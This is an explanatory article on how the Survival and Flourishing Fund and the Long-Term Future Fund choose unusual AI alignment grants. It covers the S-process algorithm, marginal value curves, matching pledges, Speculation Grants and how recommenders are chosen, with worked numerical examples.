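# How the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund decide on unusual alignment grants

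## The two funds and what makes an alignment grant unusual

AI alignment researchers try to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and to detect when systems do not. Some run experiments on trained models, while others prove theorems about how an idealised agent would learn and choose.

Two funds have supplied much of the early money for smaller and more unusual alignment projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks outside evaluators to assess each applicant numerically and calculates grants from their assessments. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a committee of part-time managers chose the grants and later explained many of its choices in public reports. In August 2026 the managers announced that they would close the LTFF. SFF continues, and its main 2026 round was its largest so far.

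### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at UC Berkeley, established SFF in 2019 with support from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. According to SFF, its first money was a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Critch had co-founded, which had received the money from Tallinn. Tallinn has been the main funder ever since, and other donors have joined for one or more rounds. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave through SFF in 2020 and 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provided about $29 million of the $63.64 million in the 2026 main round.

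SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning it collects applications, organises their evaluation and publishes recommendations, but does not pay anyone itself. The payments come from donor-advised funds (accounts at a larger charity, from which a donor recommends gifts), from the funders, or from Survival and Flourishing Corp, a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn. An "SFF grant" is therefore a recommendation that a funder has accepted. An algorithm called the S-process calculates the recommended amounts from the evaluators' estimates of what extra money would do for each applicant.

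SFF's rounds add up to a little over $210 million. SFF does not state a running total, so this figure combines the round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* with the first round of 2019 and the two latest main rounds.

| Year | Rounds counted | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | two | 2.9 |
| 2020 | two | 5.4 |
| 2021 | two | 19.4 |
| 2022 | two | 18.1 |
| 2023 | two | 42.3 |
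| 2024 | main round and a round on AI hardware | 24.0 |
| 2025 | one | 34.9 |
| 2026 | main round only | 63.6 |

This sum is too high in some ways and too low in others. The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised and Tallinn asked SFF to announce with its own. The 2025 and 2026 totals include matching pledges, which pay out only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. But the table leaves out SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications and gave about $16.6 million in 2024. With the committee's grants, the total is about $227 million.

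Only part of this money went to AI, and a smaller part to alignment. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the total recommended that year as $34.33 million. (The table's $34.9 million is higher because it includes early payments that turned out larger than the final recommendations.) *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 89 recommended organisations and assigns about $29 million to AI. That figure includes a good deal of policy work, advocacy and journalism. Alignment research in the narrow sense got less, and nobody seems to have published the amount.

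The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) can recommend grants to charities in most countries, though not in those that the United States has declared foreign adversaries. It can also recommend grants to companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Companies elsewhere would probably have to accept stricter terms, such as a commitment to open-source development. An individual researcher can apply only with a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that agrees to receive the money and take responsibility for how it is spent. This is why SFF's grant table lists Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity for a 2025 grant of $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist. For a time, a sister entity called Survival and Flourishing Projects made smaller grants to individuals, according to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* entry.

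### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF is older and much smaller. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity central to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, launched it in 2017 as one of its EA Funds. Each fund pools gifts from many donors, and appointed managers choose the grantees. The LTFF's remit was the long-term future in general, but in its last years most of its money went to reducing risks from AI.

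EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. SFF recommended about as much in its 2025 round alone. The average LTFF grant is about $43,000, while the average recommendation in SFF's 2025 round was about $386,000. The LTFF payout report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 grants totalling $982,469, and SFF's 2025 round recommended more than that for each of several organisations.

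Some of the LTFF's money has come through SFF. The same payout report recorded $675,000 that the LTFF had received from Tallinn through SFF, and SFF's grant table lists two further gifts, $1,417,000 later in 2021 and $692,000 in 2023. Together they equal about 8% of everything the LTFF has granted. In effect, SFF's evaluators had decided that the LTFF's managers would spend this money better on small projects than they could themselves.

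The LTFF could also pay individuals directly, without a sponsor, which SFF could not. It also made grants to companies and to projects close to policy. CEA was legally responsible for these grants, and they caused friction. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead wrote that many of the grants the managers had been most excited about had also created the most legal risk for CEA.

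### Four kinds of unusual grant

When people call an alignment grant unusual, weird, or speculative, they may mean any of four things, each of which creates a different kind of problem for a funder.

A grant may be unusual because it is so small that the work of evaluating it is worth a noticeable fraction of the grant. In 2026 SFF recommended $5,000 for Formal Epistemology and AI Safety, a project at Vanderbilt University. Vanderbilt is a large, old institution and the paperwork for a gift to it is routine, so the grant is unusual mainly because it is so small.

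The grantee may lack a track record. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, launched in 2023, and SFF recommended $643,000 for it in the second funding round of that year. The grant was sizeable and plenty of specialists thought the subject important, but Apollo had very little finished work to show, so an evaluator had to judge the founders and their plan.

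A grant can also be unusual because the grantee follows an agenda that few specialists share. The best-known case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. For many years it worked on mathematical questions about ideal reasoners while most of the field moved to experiments on neural networks. Its leaders now argue that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely and that governments should stop the attempt. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI in 2025. Many alignment researchers respect the institute but don't believe its approach will work, and they will tell a funder so if asked.

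Finally, a grant may be legally or reputationally awkward. The 2026 round recommended $90,000, including $75,000 from Tallinn, for Softmax, a company that does alignment research. Giving philanthropic money to a company takes more checking than giving it to a charity. SFF tells applicants that charities typically receive their money within about 20 business days, though further checks can add one to three months. It says companies go through due diligence, including background checks, which can itself take one to three months. Reputational risk is harder to define, but it includes grants that critics could present as payments to friends or as politics. A $10,000 grant of this kind can embarrass a charity as much as a large one.

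Some grantees combine several of these properties. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) supports work on what it means, mathematically, for something to be an agent with beliefs and goals, a topic that only a small circle of theorists pursues. It first appears in SFF's grant table in 2025, with two projects. The smaller one, on algorithm design, received $79,000, about a fifth of the round's average. AFFINE also needed another charity, Ashgro, to receive the money.

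More often a grant has only some of these properties. A $20,000 stipend for a graduate to spend a few months on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is small and may go to someone with no record, but the work is standard. MIRI has an unorthodox agenda, but it has existed since 2000 and anyone can look at how it uses money. The properties also change over time. By 2026 Apollo Research had a record, and SFF had supported it again in 2024. In the meantime the recipient named in the grant table had become Apollo Research PBC, a company. Funding Apollo had begun as a bet on unproven people, and it now involved the extra checks that companies bring.

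The distinction matters for judging whether a fund is good at unusual grants. A fund can be excellent at small grants, because it decides quickly and with little overhead, but reject every agenda its managers find implausible. Another can give large sums to heterodox theory but have no way to pay a student.

### Why large foundations pass such projects over

The most mundane reason is the fixed cost of a grant. Staff have to read the application, talk to the applicant, ask for references, check the legal position and draw up an agreement, and this work does not shrink in proportion to the sum. Suppose it takes 40 hours at $100 an hour. That $4,000 is 20% of a $20,000 stipend but only 0.2% of a $2 million grant. A foundation with a few programme officers and hundreds of millions of dollars to place will sensibly spend their time on the larger grant. For the applicant, though, the small sum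 may decide whether the project happens.

Another difficulty is that few people can judge alignment research. It takes years to learn to tell a promising piece of alignment theory from a confused one, and most people who can are busy doing the research. The LTFF's outgoing lead thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to acquire this judgement. The lead wrote that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without long prior experience in it, and so find it hard to become convinced of ideas that are promising but overlooked or "low status". A foundation can ask outside experts, but when few specialists share an agenda, most of the experts will have already decided against it, and the rest may well be the applicant's colleagues.

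Another difficulty is that results come late or never. An experiment on a current model may produce a paper within the year. A theory of how far more capable agents would behave may have no decisive test until such agents exist, and most such theories will presumably fail without anyone being able to say when. A programme officer who has to justify last year's spending to a board has little to show for such a grant. SFF openly accepts this and describes its approach as hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for a rare large success.

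These reasons mattered more in 2017 than they do now. When the LTFF started, few other funders made grants in AI safety. Since then, as its outgoing lead acknowledged, other grantmakers have set up high-volume programmes for technical safety research and for people moving into the field. An applicant with a standard project and a modest budget now has more places to apply, but heterodox agendas and legally awkward cases probably still have few. Moskovitz's part in the 2026 round suggests that a shortage of people able to judge such projects is a large part of the problem. He is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field, yet in SFF's round, where outside evaluators did the judging, $198,000 of his money went to one small programme, the research on the foundations of formal verification led by James Payor. Tallinn's share of that grant was $9,000.

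## Marginal value curves and how the S-process turns them into grants

In the S-process, recommenders judge the applicants and each funder judges the recommenders. This separation is why two funders' contributions to the same programme can differ as widely as Moskovitz's and Tallinn's did for James Payor's. Recommenders and funders express their judgements as marginal value curves, which an algorithm uses to calculate the grants.

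Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method together, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure and has served as an LTFF manager. The "S" stands for simulation, and SFF describes the method as "multi-funder delegation of public goods funding" in the title of its presentation. Alignment research is a public good in the economist's sense, because everyone benefits from it whoever pays. Each donor therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, and a method for sharing the cost has to deal with that.

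### What a marginal value curve claims

A marginal value curve is a recommender's estimate of how much good the next dollar would do for one applicant at each level of funding. If v(x) is the value of the next dollar once the applicant has received x dollars, the value of a whole grant is the area under the curve from zero to the size of the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* uses the term "marginal value functions" for these curves, and the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) uses "marginal utility functions".

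The simplest curve is a straight line, such as v(x) = 10 − x/20, with x in thousands of dollars. The first dollar is worth 10, each further $20,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by 1, and the line reaches zero at $200,000.

The curve's starting height is an estimate of how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, compared with the first dollar to every other applicant. It can easily be mistaken for a rating of the applicant's quality. If a rich donor will already cover an excellent group's whole budget, SFF's first dollar changes almost nothing, and the curve should start low. The curve for a mediocre group about to run out of money might need to start higher.

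The slope represents an estimate of how quickly additional money becomes less valuable. For a researcher who needs a year's salary, the curve should stay nearly flat up to that sum and then drop steeply. For an organisation that could hire ten more people of similar ability, it should slope gently over a wide range of funding.

The zero point is the amount of funding beyond which the recommender thinks another dollar would do no good. Recommenders also have to consider whether a dollar would do more good later. In the 2021 round, the app listed a fictitious applicant, "hold", and any money a recommender gave it stayed with the funders for future rounds. A recommender who valued "hold" at 2 would stop funding a group when its curve fell to 2, before it reached zero.

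The numbers have no natural unit. If a recommender multiplied all their curve values by a thousand, the algorithm would make the same choices, because it only uses them to find which applicant that recommender values most at each moment. So a 10 from one recommender and an 8 from another do not show that the first cares more.

In 2021 the app built each curve from three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar had no value, and how much the line between those points bent. This method is quick and stops people from naming a grant size without considering what the money would do, but some reasonable views are hard to draw this way. For example, a line with a single bend can't show that a group has an excellent use for its first $150,000, a dull but acceptable use for another $300,000, and no use for more.

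### From curves to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the algorithm most fully when it announced the grants from that year's second round. Simulated recommenders take turns giving money away, each to the applicant that its recommender's curves rank highest at that point. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders. A curve's starting height shows how much the funder values letting that recommender direct the first dollar, and the curve reaches zero at the sum beyond which the funder would not want that person to direct any more.

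With one funder, the calculation works roughly as follows. Let m be the money a recommender has directed so far and g the money an applicant has received so far from everyone.

1. Start with m and g at zero for everybody.
2. Find the recommender whose curve, at that person's current m, is highest in the funder's view.
3. On that recommender's own curves, find the applicant whose value at its current g is highest.
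4. Give that applicant a small slice of money, $1,000 in past rounds. Its g rises by $1,000, and so does the recommender's m.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the money runs out or every remaining curve has reached zero.

The grants are the final values of g. Because g includes money from all the recommenders, each gift to a group lowers the value that the other recommenders place on giving it more. A recommender whose favourite group has already received plenty from others will move on to a second choice, and can end up recorded as the source of money for groups far from the top of their list.

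Each funder has a set of curves over the recommenders. If Moskovitz trusts a recommender who is keen on Payor's work and Tallinn trusts that person much less, their contributions will differ, even if both read the same notes and heard the same discussions. SFF has not published the curves behind that grant, and funders can also change amounts by hand at the end, so this is only one possible explanation for the gap.

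The calculation runs many times in a round as recommenders compare results, argue, and change their curves. In 2023 they also voted on which disagreements to discuss. Before giving any money, funders can use what SFF calls "counterfactual delegation scenarios" to see which grants would likely result if they trusted one recommender more and another less. At the end, funders may adjust the results or make grants that the calculation did not recommend. If an applicant has already received a Speculation Grant, SFF deducts it from the recommended amount, and the applicant keeps the Speculation Grant if it was the larger of the two.

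In the 2019 S-process, recommenders worked in a spreadsheet and there was a veto power, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. A veto is dangerous for a heterodox group because one determined opponent can stop its grant. Later rounds replaced the veto with a public disendorsement. SFF marks a disendorsed grant with an asterisk, but the money still goes out.

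In 2023 SFF had to account for Lightspeed Grants, which had similar applicants and the same main funder. SFF fixed the Lightspeed amounts first and used them as inputs to its own calculation. A group with $100,000 from Lightspeed would, in effect, start $100,000 along its curve. The platform that Habryka announced in *Lightcone Commons* starts from the same principle of funding what you value most, but people who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to the money they are giving away.

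### A champion, two sceptics and $300,000

Suppose three recommenders, A, B and C, each have $100,000 to direct. There are two applicants, a heterodox group X and an established group Y. Let x and y be the amounts X and Y have received, in thousands of dollars. A values X at 10 − x/20 and Y at 5 − y/100. B and C both value X at 0 and Y at 8 − y/100.

B and C give everything to Y because they see no use for X. A starts with X because A values the first dollar to X at 10, compared with 5 for Y. After A has spent the whole $100,000 on X, A values the next dollar to X at 10 − 5 = 5. B and C have by then brought Y to $200,000, so A values the next dollar to Y at only 5 − 2 = 3 and never has a reason to switch. X gets $100,000 and Y gets $200,000, although two of the three recommenders think X is worthless.

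If a single recommender with the average of the three value curves spent the same $300,000, all of it would go to Y. The average value of the first dollar is 10/3, or about 3.33, at X and 21/3 = 7 at Y. The curve for Y falls by 1 for each $100,000, so it would reach 3.33 only after Y had received about $367,000, which is more than the budget.

Changing the budgets matters as much as changing the rule. Suppose the funder values the first dollar A directs at 7 and the first dollar B or C directs at 10, and each curve falls by 1 for every $20,000 directed. The funder's money then goes to B and C until each has $60,000, and after that the three share the remainder equally. A ends with $60,000, and B and C with $120,000 each. A still spends everything on X, so X now gets $60,000.

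| Who spends the $300,000 | X receives | Y receives |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C with $100,000 each | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| A with $60,000, B and C with $120,000 each | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| B and C only, with $150,000 each | $0 | $300,000 |
| A with $200,000, B and C with $50,000 each | $133,000 | $167,000 |
| The average of the three | $0 | $300,000 |

When A has $200,000, A gives money only to X until X has $120,000. At that point A values the next dollar to X at 4, the same as a dollar to Y, and starts to divide the money between them. Doubling A's budget raises the grant to X by only a third, because A's marginal value curve for X falls steeply.

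The method therefore protects a champion's choice from the other recommenders but not from the funder. B and C cannot outvote A. They can only persuade A to lower the curve or persuade the funder to trust A less. If the funder gives A no budget, X gets nothing, however enthusiastic A is. The method is of little use to X unless the funder wants some money to go through people like A.

According to a summary of SFF's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process is meant to favour what at least one recommender is excited to fund over what every recommender is excited to fund. SFF repeated this in 2023 and added that the grants do not represent the group's "average" opinion.

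One weakness of the rule is that it treats indifference and alarm alike. B might think X is harmless but useless, while C thinks it would speed up dangerous work. Both give X nothing, and X still gets A's money.

### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

In 2025 SFF added the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The method section of that year's announcement explains it but does not include the statement about favouring what one recommender is excited to fund, which still appears in the notes under the grants table. That statement fits awkwardly with averaging, which favours whatever most recommenders like and, in the example above, leaves X with nothing.

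But the Synthetic Mean Recommender is only one of several participants. Suppose that in the example A, B, C and their average each have $75,000. The average spends its share on Y, so X, the champion's choice, gets $75,000 and Y gets $225,000. X loses a quarter of its grant because the funder moved a quarter of the money to the average. In the real round, $3.58 million came through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a little over a tenth of the total.

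Recommenders who take turns can neglect a group that is everyone's second choice, so there is a good case for allocating some money by their average curves. For example, three recommenders might each value a different favourite at 9 and the other two favourites at 0, while all three value a fourth group, Q, at 6. With small budgets, each spends everything on their favourite, and Q gets nothing even though it is the only applicant they all like. The favourites average 3 and Q averages 6, so money allocated by the average curves goes to Q.

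Unlike turn-taking, a raw average would let a recommender who happens to write everything in the hundreds dominate, because the numbers have no common unit. In the example, if A multiplied every value by ten, the average would start X at about 33 and Y at 22, putting X first in line even though A's preferences had not changed. SFF says that it weights the curves to give each recommender "an equal amount of influence", which must involve some rescaling, but it does not state the formula. The formula matters because rescaling every recommender to the same highest value would divide influence between someone with one strong preference and someone with forty mild ones quite differently than rescaling to the same total area would.

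### Matching pledges

The 2025 round was also the first in which applicants could ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge. Each pledge has a maximum and a deadline, and the group chooses the rate, from 0.25 to 4. The rate is the number of dollars the funder gives for each outside dollar, so at 0.25 a group must raise four dollars to collect one.

Groups that accepted these terms received what the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls a "boost to their evaluations". The algorithm adds in the effect of the outside money that the group has to raise. SFF did not publish the formula with the grants, but the reasoning is simple. At rate r, each pledged dollar requires 1/r dollars from outside. If k is the share of that outside money that would otherwise have gone to something useless, a pledged dollar is worth about v × (1 + k/r), as long as the curve does not fall much as the money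 is added.

With an ordinary grant, a group whose first dollar is worth 6 waits behind a group whose first dollar is worth 8. If k is one half, a pledge at a rate of 1 raises the value of that first dollar from 6 to 9, which puts the group ahead. A rate of 0.25 raises it to 18, but a rate of 3 raises it only to 7, so the group still waits. The boost is largest for groups that promise to raise the most for each dollar from SFF.

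The right size for the boost depends heavily on k, which nobody observes. If the outside donors would have given anyway, k is zero and there should be no boost. The boost should also be small if they take the money from another alignment project that is just as good. Outside money also moves the group along its own curve. A group that collects a $100,000 pledge at 0.25 has $500,000 in total. If its curve reached zero at $200,000, most of the outside money did no good, and a boost that ignored this would be far too large.

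Of the 29 groups with pledges in 2025, 22 chose a rate of 1. Four chose 0.25, including FAR AI, an alignment research organisation, which had to raise about $2.9 million from other donors to collect its full $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 and needed $90,000 to collect $270,000. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the round's recommendations, more than a quarter.

The programme partly undoes the protection that an enthusiastic recommender gives a group with an unorthodox agenda. If the group has few other supporters, it may score well and still not collect the money. All but $215,000 of MIRI's 2025 recommendation was a pledge at a rate of 1, which MIRI could collect only by finding other donors. MIRI has a long-standing donor base, but a new theory group probably doesn't, so it has to choose between a lower score and a grant it may never receive.

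Recommenders don't seem to have found pledges easy to handle either. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of that year's recommenders reports that SFF explained the details only at the very end of the process. The recommender expected that several colleagues had left the pledge settings at their defaults, which may be wrong in a consistent direction. This is one participant's impression, which they say the post doesn't justify. But the settings require a recommender to estimate something like k for dozens of groups, and most busy people would leave the defaults in place.

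### When a curve misstates a view

Even when the calculation is correct, it can produce bad grants if the curves do not match what the recommenders believe. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes one experienced recommender whose curves initially reached zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. Taken literally, this means that no organisation in the round, however large or capable, could do anything useful with a dollar beyond that. The recommender extended some of the curves after the post's author objected.

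A participant in the same round, who thought they might be the person in question, commented that the choice "made more sense in context". It may well have, since the far end of a curve has no effect if the group never gets that much money, and in 2025 only one organisation received more than $1.7 million. But the 2026 round gave away nearly twice as much, and because the curves count money from everybody, this recommender's simulated budget would have stopped going to any group that the others had already brought to $1.7 million. Staff at SFC, the company that runs SFF's rounds, disputed several other points in the post but not this one.

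Errors in the curve's height are more subtle. Suppose a recommender believes that X's first dollar does a hundred times as much good as Y's, but enters 10 and 5 because few people are comfortable entering 100 and 1. If X's marginal value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000, scores of 100 and 1 would give X $198,000 before Y gets anything. With scores of 10 and 5, Y starts to receive money once X has $100,000. Both sets of scores rank X above Y, but the moderate ones can cut X's grant by about half. This matters a lot for unusual projects, because supporters of hits-based giving believe that the best opportunities are many times better than typical ones. Moderate scores shift money from those opportunities to merely good ones.

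The 2026 post argues that SFF's recommenders give too little attention to how long an applicant's savings will last and to whether Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, would fund the applicant instead. A recommender who draws a high curve for a group that Good Ventures already funds in full may only save Good Ventures money. This mistake hurts heterodox groups, which are less likely to have a large funder.

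After four rounds with SFF, thezvi (2026) complains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the marginal value of a dollar has to reflect "a lot of conflicting considerations". A recommender may think that a group does excellent research, has a poor manager, would set a bad example if funded generously, and will probably find money elsewhere. The recommender must then combine all these judgments into one line on a graph. Thezvi sees no remedy that wouldn't make the process even more complicated.

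### How far recommenders and applicants can game it

The system would fail if recommenders gained much by drawing false curves. Thezvi thinks they can gain something this way, but only in ways that are obvious. He says SFF does unusually well at getting everyone to cooperate and at shutting out people who try to exploit the process.

The main temptation to draw a dishonest curve comes from the public goods problem. Suppose B and C have $100,000 each. Both value the first dollar to Y at 8. Each also has a favourite that the other considers worthless, and values the first dollar to it at 7. These values fall by 1 for every $100,000 a project receives. If both draw honest curves, Y gets about $133,000 and each favourite gets about $33,000.

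Now suppose B pretends to care less about Y and enters 7 − y/100. C keeps paying for Y, so B's curves keep directing B's money to B's favourite. Y ends with $100,000, all of it from C, while B's favourite gets $100,000 and C's favourite gets nothing. Compared with the outcome when B is honest, this is about 16% better by B's true values and about 38% worse by C's.

A recommender who argued for Y in every meeting and then gave it a zero would stand out. But here B lowered a curve by one point out of eight, which looks the same as an honest change of mind. So thezvi's claim that gaming is obvious seems right for crude misreporting but doubtful for small adjustments. SFF lets recommenders publish their own inputs but doesn't publish the full set of curves, so outsiders can't check how often this happens.

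*SFF is very suboptimal* explains that recommenders do not learn their budgets until the end of the round. This limits the damage, because a recommender who misstates a curve has to guess how much money a funder will entrust to a colleague. If C turns out to have only $20,000, B's trick brings Y just $60,000, where honest curves would have brought it $110,000, and the result is slightly worse than honesty by B's own values.

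Applicants can also influence the curves, by the simpler method of persuading a recommender that they could use more money. Suppose a recommender draws a straight line that starts at a marginal value of 10, and their other options are worth 5. They will give the applicant half the amount at which the line reaches zero. If the applicant persuades them that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, the grant doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, with no improvement in the work. A recommender who notices this can correct for it by bending the curve. The bias favours organisations with expansive plans over a theorist who needs only one salary and says so.

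Recommenders can also face pressure that doesn't lead them to report false numbers. Their influence depends on the funder's trust, so they have a reason to choose groups that the funder will like. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a post that compares the method with ordinary foundations, argues that this pressure may be stronger in an S-process because recommenders know they are competing for the funder's approval. Habryka replied that competition also leads evaluators with different worldviews to criticize each other's reasoning in front of the funder, while a foundation's employees share a reputation and tend to protect it.

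Habryka's answer is persuasive about bad arguments, since a rival has every reason to expose them. It helps less when the funder and most of the recommenders share a prejudice against a group. In the example, A knows that supporting X may reduce the funder's trust in A, and with it the money for everything else A wants to fund. The safe course for A is to draw X's curve a little lower than A thinks it should be, and no other recommender would have reason to object.

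## Delegation: who chooses SFF's recommenders and how a round runs

In the example with three recommenders, X got its $100,000 because somebody had invited A and A had read X's application with some care. A real heterodox group can't count on a recommender like A being invited or reading its application carefully. The group usually has to persuade one of SFF's quick grantors first, and then its application competes with a couple of hundred others for the attention of about a dozen part-time evaluators.

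### The form and the Speculation Grant

Every applicant fills in the same Google Form, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts all year. The form is also a request for a Speculation Grant, which is how applicants normally get into the round. Tallinn or one of SFF's advisors chooses the "speculators" who approve these requests, and speculators may stay anonymous. SFF expects them to balance its mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own view of what makes a project strong. There are 30 to 40 speculators, according to a reply under *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*.

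Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22, and speculators had until May 6 to approve grants that would qualify a group for that round. A group that won a Speculation Grant after May 6 still got the money, but its application went into the next round. Most groups receive the money within a month of approval.

Recommenders can "whitelist" any application that arrived on time, which admits it without a Speculation Grant. SFF describes this as rare and reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only applications that reached evaluation, so it doesn't show how many requests speculators refuse.

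The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants table lists no Speculation Grant for six of the nearly 90 recommended programmes, including AFFINE's algorithm-design project. SFF doesn't say how that project got in, but the most likely explanation is that a recommender whitelisted it.

A large group of speculators ought to help applicants with unusual proposals. If each speculator independently has a 5% chance of liking such a proposal, the chance that at least one of 35 likes it is about 83%, compared with about 46% for 12 recommenders. The real odds are worse, though still better with 35 people than with 12, because the same few people chose all the speculators, who probably don't all read every request.

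Speculation Grants also made up much of the money for some theoretical projects in 2025:

| Programme | Speculation Grant | Final recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $20,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $200,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $130,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $20,000 | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $50,000 | $140,000 |
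| Live Theory | $30,000 | $128,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 |

These eight Speculation Grants add up to about half the total of the eight final recommendations, compared with a little over a fifth for the round as a whole. The eight were hand-picked, and the Eisenstat programme shows how much the share varies. For Wentworth, though, more than three quarters of the year's money came through the quick route.

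The recommenders' curves produced only $85,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. Speculators granted it $150,000 more than that, and an applicant keeps the larger amount. The $150,000 difference is about a quarter of the $0.59 million by which Speculation Grants exceeded final recommendations across the whole round.

SFF refills the speculators' budgets when it settles their grants in a round, which may limit their freedom. If the refill depends on how much the recommenders later value the same applicants, a speculator who keeps backing agendas the recommenders dislike will run out of money.

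### Who picks the recommenders

SFF and the round's funders draw up a list of candidate recommenders, and SFF invites people from it. In 2026 SFF also asked the public to suggest names. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who publishes as thezvi, served as a recommender in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. By his account of the 2021 round, Tallinn chose the candidates with some input from the other funders, then picked the final group partly by a few rules of thumb, such as mixing perspectives and combining new people with returning ones, and partly at random.

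Six to twelve recommenders usually serve in a round, and three to six of them have served before. They can keep their names private, as three of the twelve did in 2025. The publicly named recommenders in that year's main track were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI; Nathan Labenz, a podcast host; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge.

So two of MIRI's leaders were helping to give out the money, though that did not obviously help the institute. In 2021 recommenders declared their conflicts of interest, the group voted on them, and nobody could fund an applicant with whom they had a conflict. If SFF still applied that rule in 2025, Bourgon and Soares could give MIRI nothing. Main track recommenders directed $46,000 to MIRI, and recommenders in the freedom track, where Mowshowitz sat, directed $1,561,000. In 2021 the rule had kept Mowshowitz out of the decision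 on Lightcone, which he believed cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

When SFF invites the closest allies of a group with an unorthodox agenda to be recommenders, the people who understand its work best may therefore be too close to the group to fund it. They can still answer colleagues' questions about it and fund other groups that work on similar problems.

### What Tallinn asks for and what the tracks do

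Recommenders spend other people's money, and SFF tells applicants and speculators what Tallinn cares about. Shapira (2026), then a recommender in that year's main track, summarised Tallinn's priorities in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Tallinn's top priority is to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He divides the work into restrictive efforts, which slow or block dangerous AI, and constructive efforts, which try to make AI's arrival go well.

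The restrictive list includes certification of large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws and a global off switch. The constructive list includes tools that improve collective intelligence, hardware that can shut itself down, guaranteed safe AI (systems with quantitative safety guidelines that humans can read), and "protective moralities", which might lead an AI that nobody controls to treat people well.

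Neither list includes the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason about itself. Guaranteed safe AI is the closest item, though the connection needs explaining. But SFF's evaluators may support work outside the priorities and sometimes do, according to Granted AI, a grant directory that appears to copy SFF's own answers to applicants. Mowshowitz described the same tension in 2021, writing that the funders wanted recommenders to use their own judgement but also to make recommendations that served the funders' values.

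For 2026 SFF planned three tracks in the main round and three separate theme rounds.

| Track or theme round | Aim | Recommenders | Expected budget, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | Survival and flourishing in general | 6 | 10–20 |
| Freedom track | Prevent concentrations of authority and use AI to strengthen freedom | 3 | 2–4 |
| Fairness track | Use AI to empower the disempowered | 3 | 2–4 |
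| Climate change | Causes and effects of climate change | Own panel | 2–4 |
| Animal welfare | Welfare of animals, by any approach | Own panel | 2–4 |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | Enhancement technology and the ethics of using it | Own panel | 2–4 |

Applicants in the main round can flag their application for the freedom or fairness track, but recommenders in all three tracks can evaluate every admitted application. In a theme round, applicants fill in an extra form, and only that theme's panel reads the application. A speculator can also send an application to a theme round that the applicant didn't choose, if the speculator thinks it has a better chance there.

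The track labels mattered very little in 2025. SFF had expected to give out $2 million to $4 million through the freedom track, but its three recommenders directed $13.99 million. Applications that targeted freedom alone got only $1.11 million from the whole round. SFF acknowledged that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinction meant less. In practice, the two special tracks put six more people on the panel, any of whom could champion an applicant in whom the main track had little interest. For a group like MIRI, that probably mattered more than any change in the stated aims.

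The forecasts for 2026 were no more accurate. The three budgets in the main round totaled $14 million to $28 million, but the round ended at more than twice the higher figure. SFF's guide for applicants named Tallinn as the funder, yet nearly half of the final money came from Moskovitz. An applicant who had tailored a proposal to Tallinn's priorities was therefore also applying to Moskovitz without knowing it.

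### What the process rewarded in 2021

In the 2021 round, Mowshowitz saw clearly how the rules differed from what worked. Six recommenders distributed about $9.6 million. They made a first pass through the applications, looked into some more closely, and argued in several meetings before finalizing their curves.

Afterwards he listed what an organisation should do if it only wanted money, and made clear that he disliked the list. It should ask for a lot, describe its impact in a familiar form, show that it can carry out its plans, know insiders, and avoid anything that makes people uncomfortable. Evaluators had little time, so they checked which cause a project belonged to, whether anyone knew the people, and whether the project might backfire.

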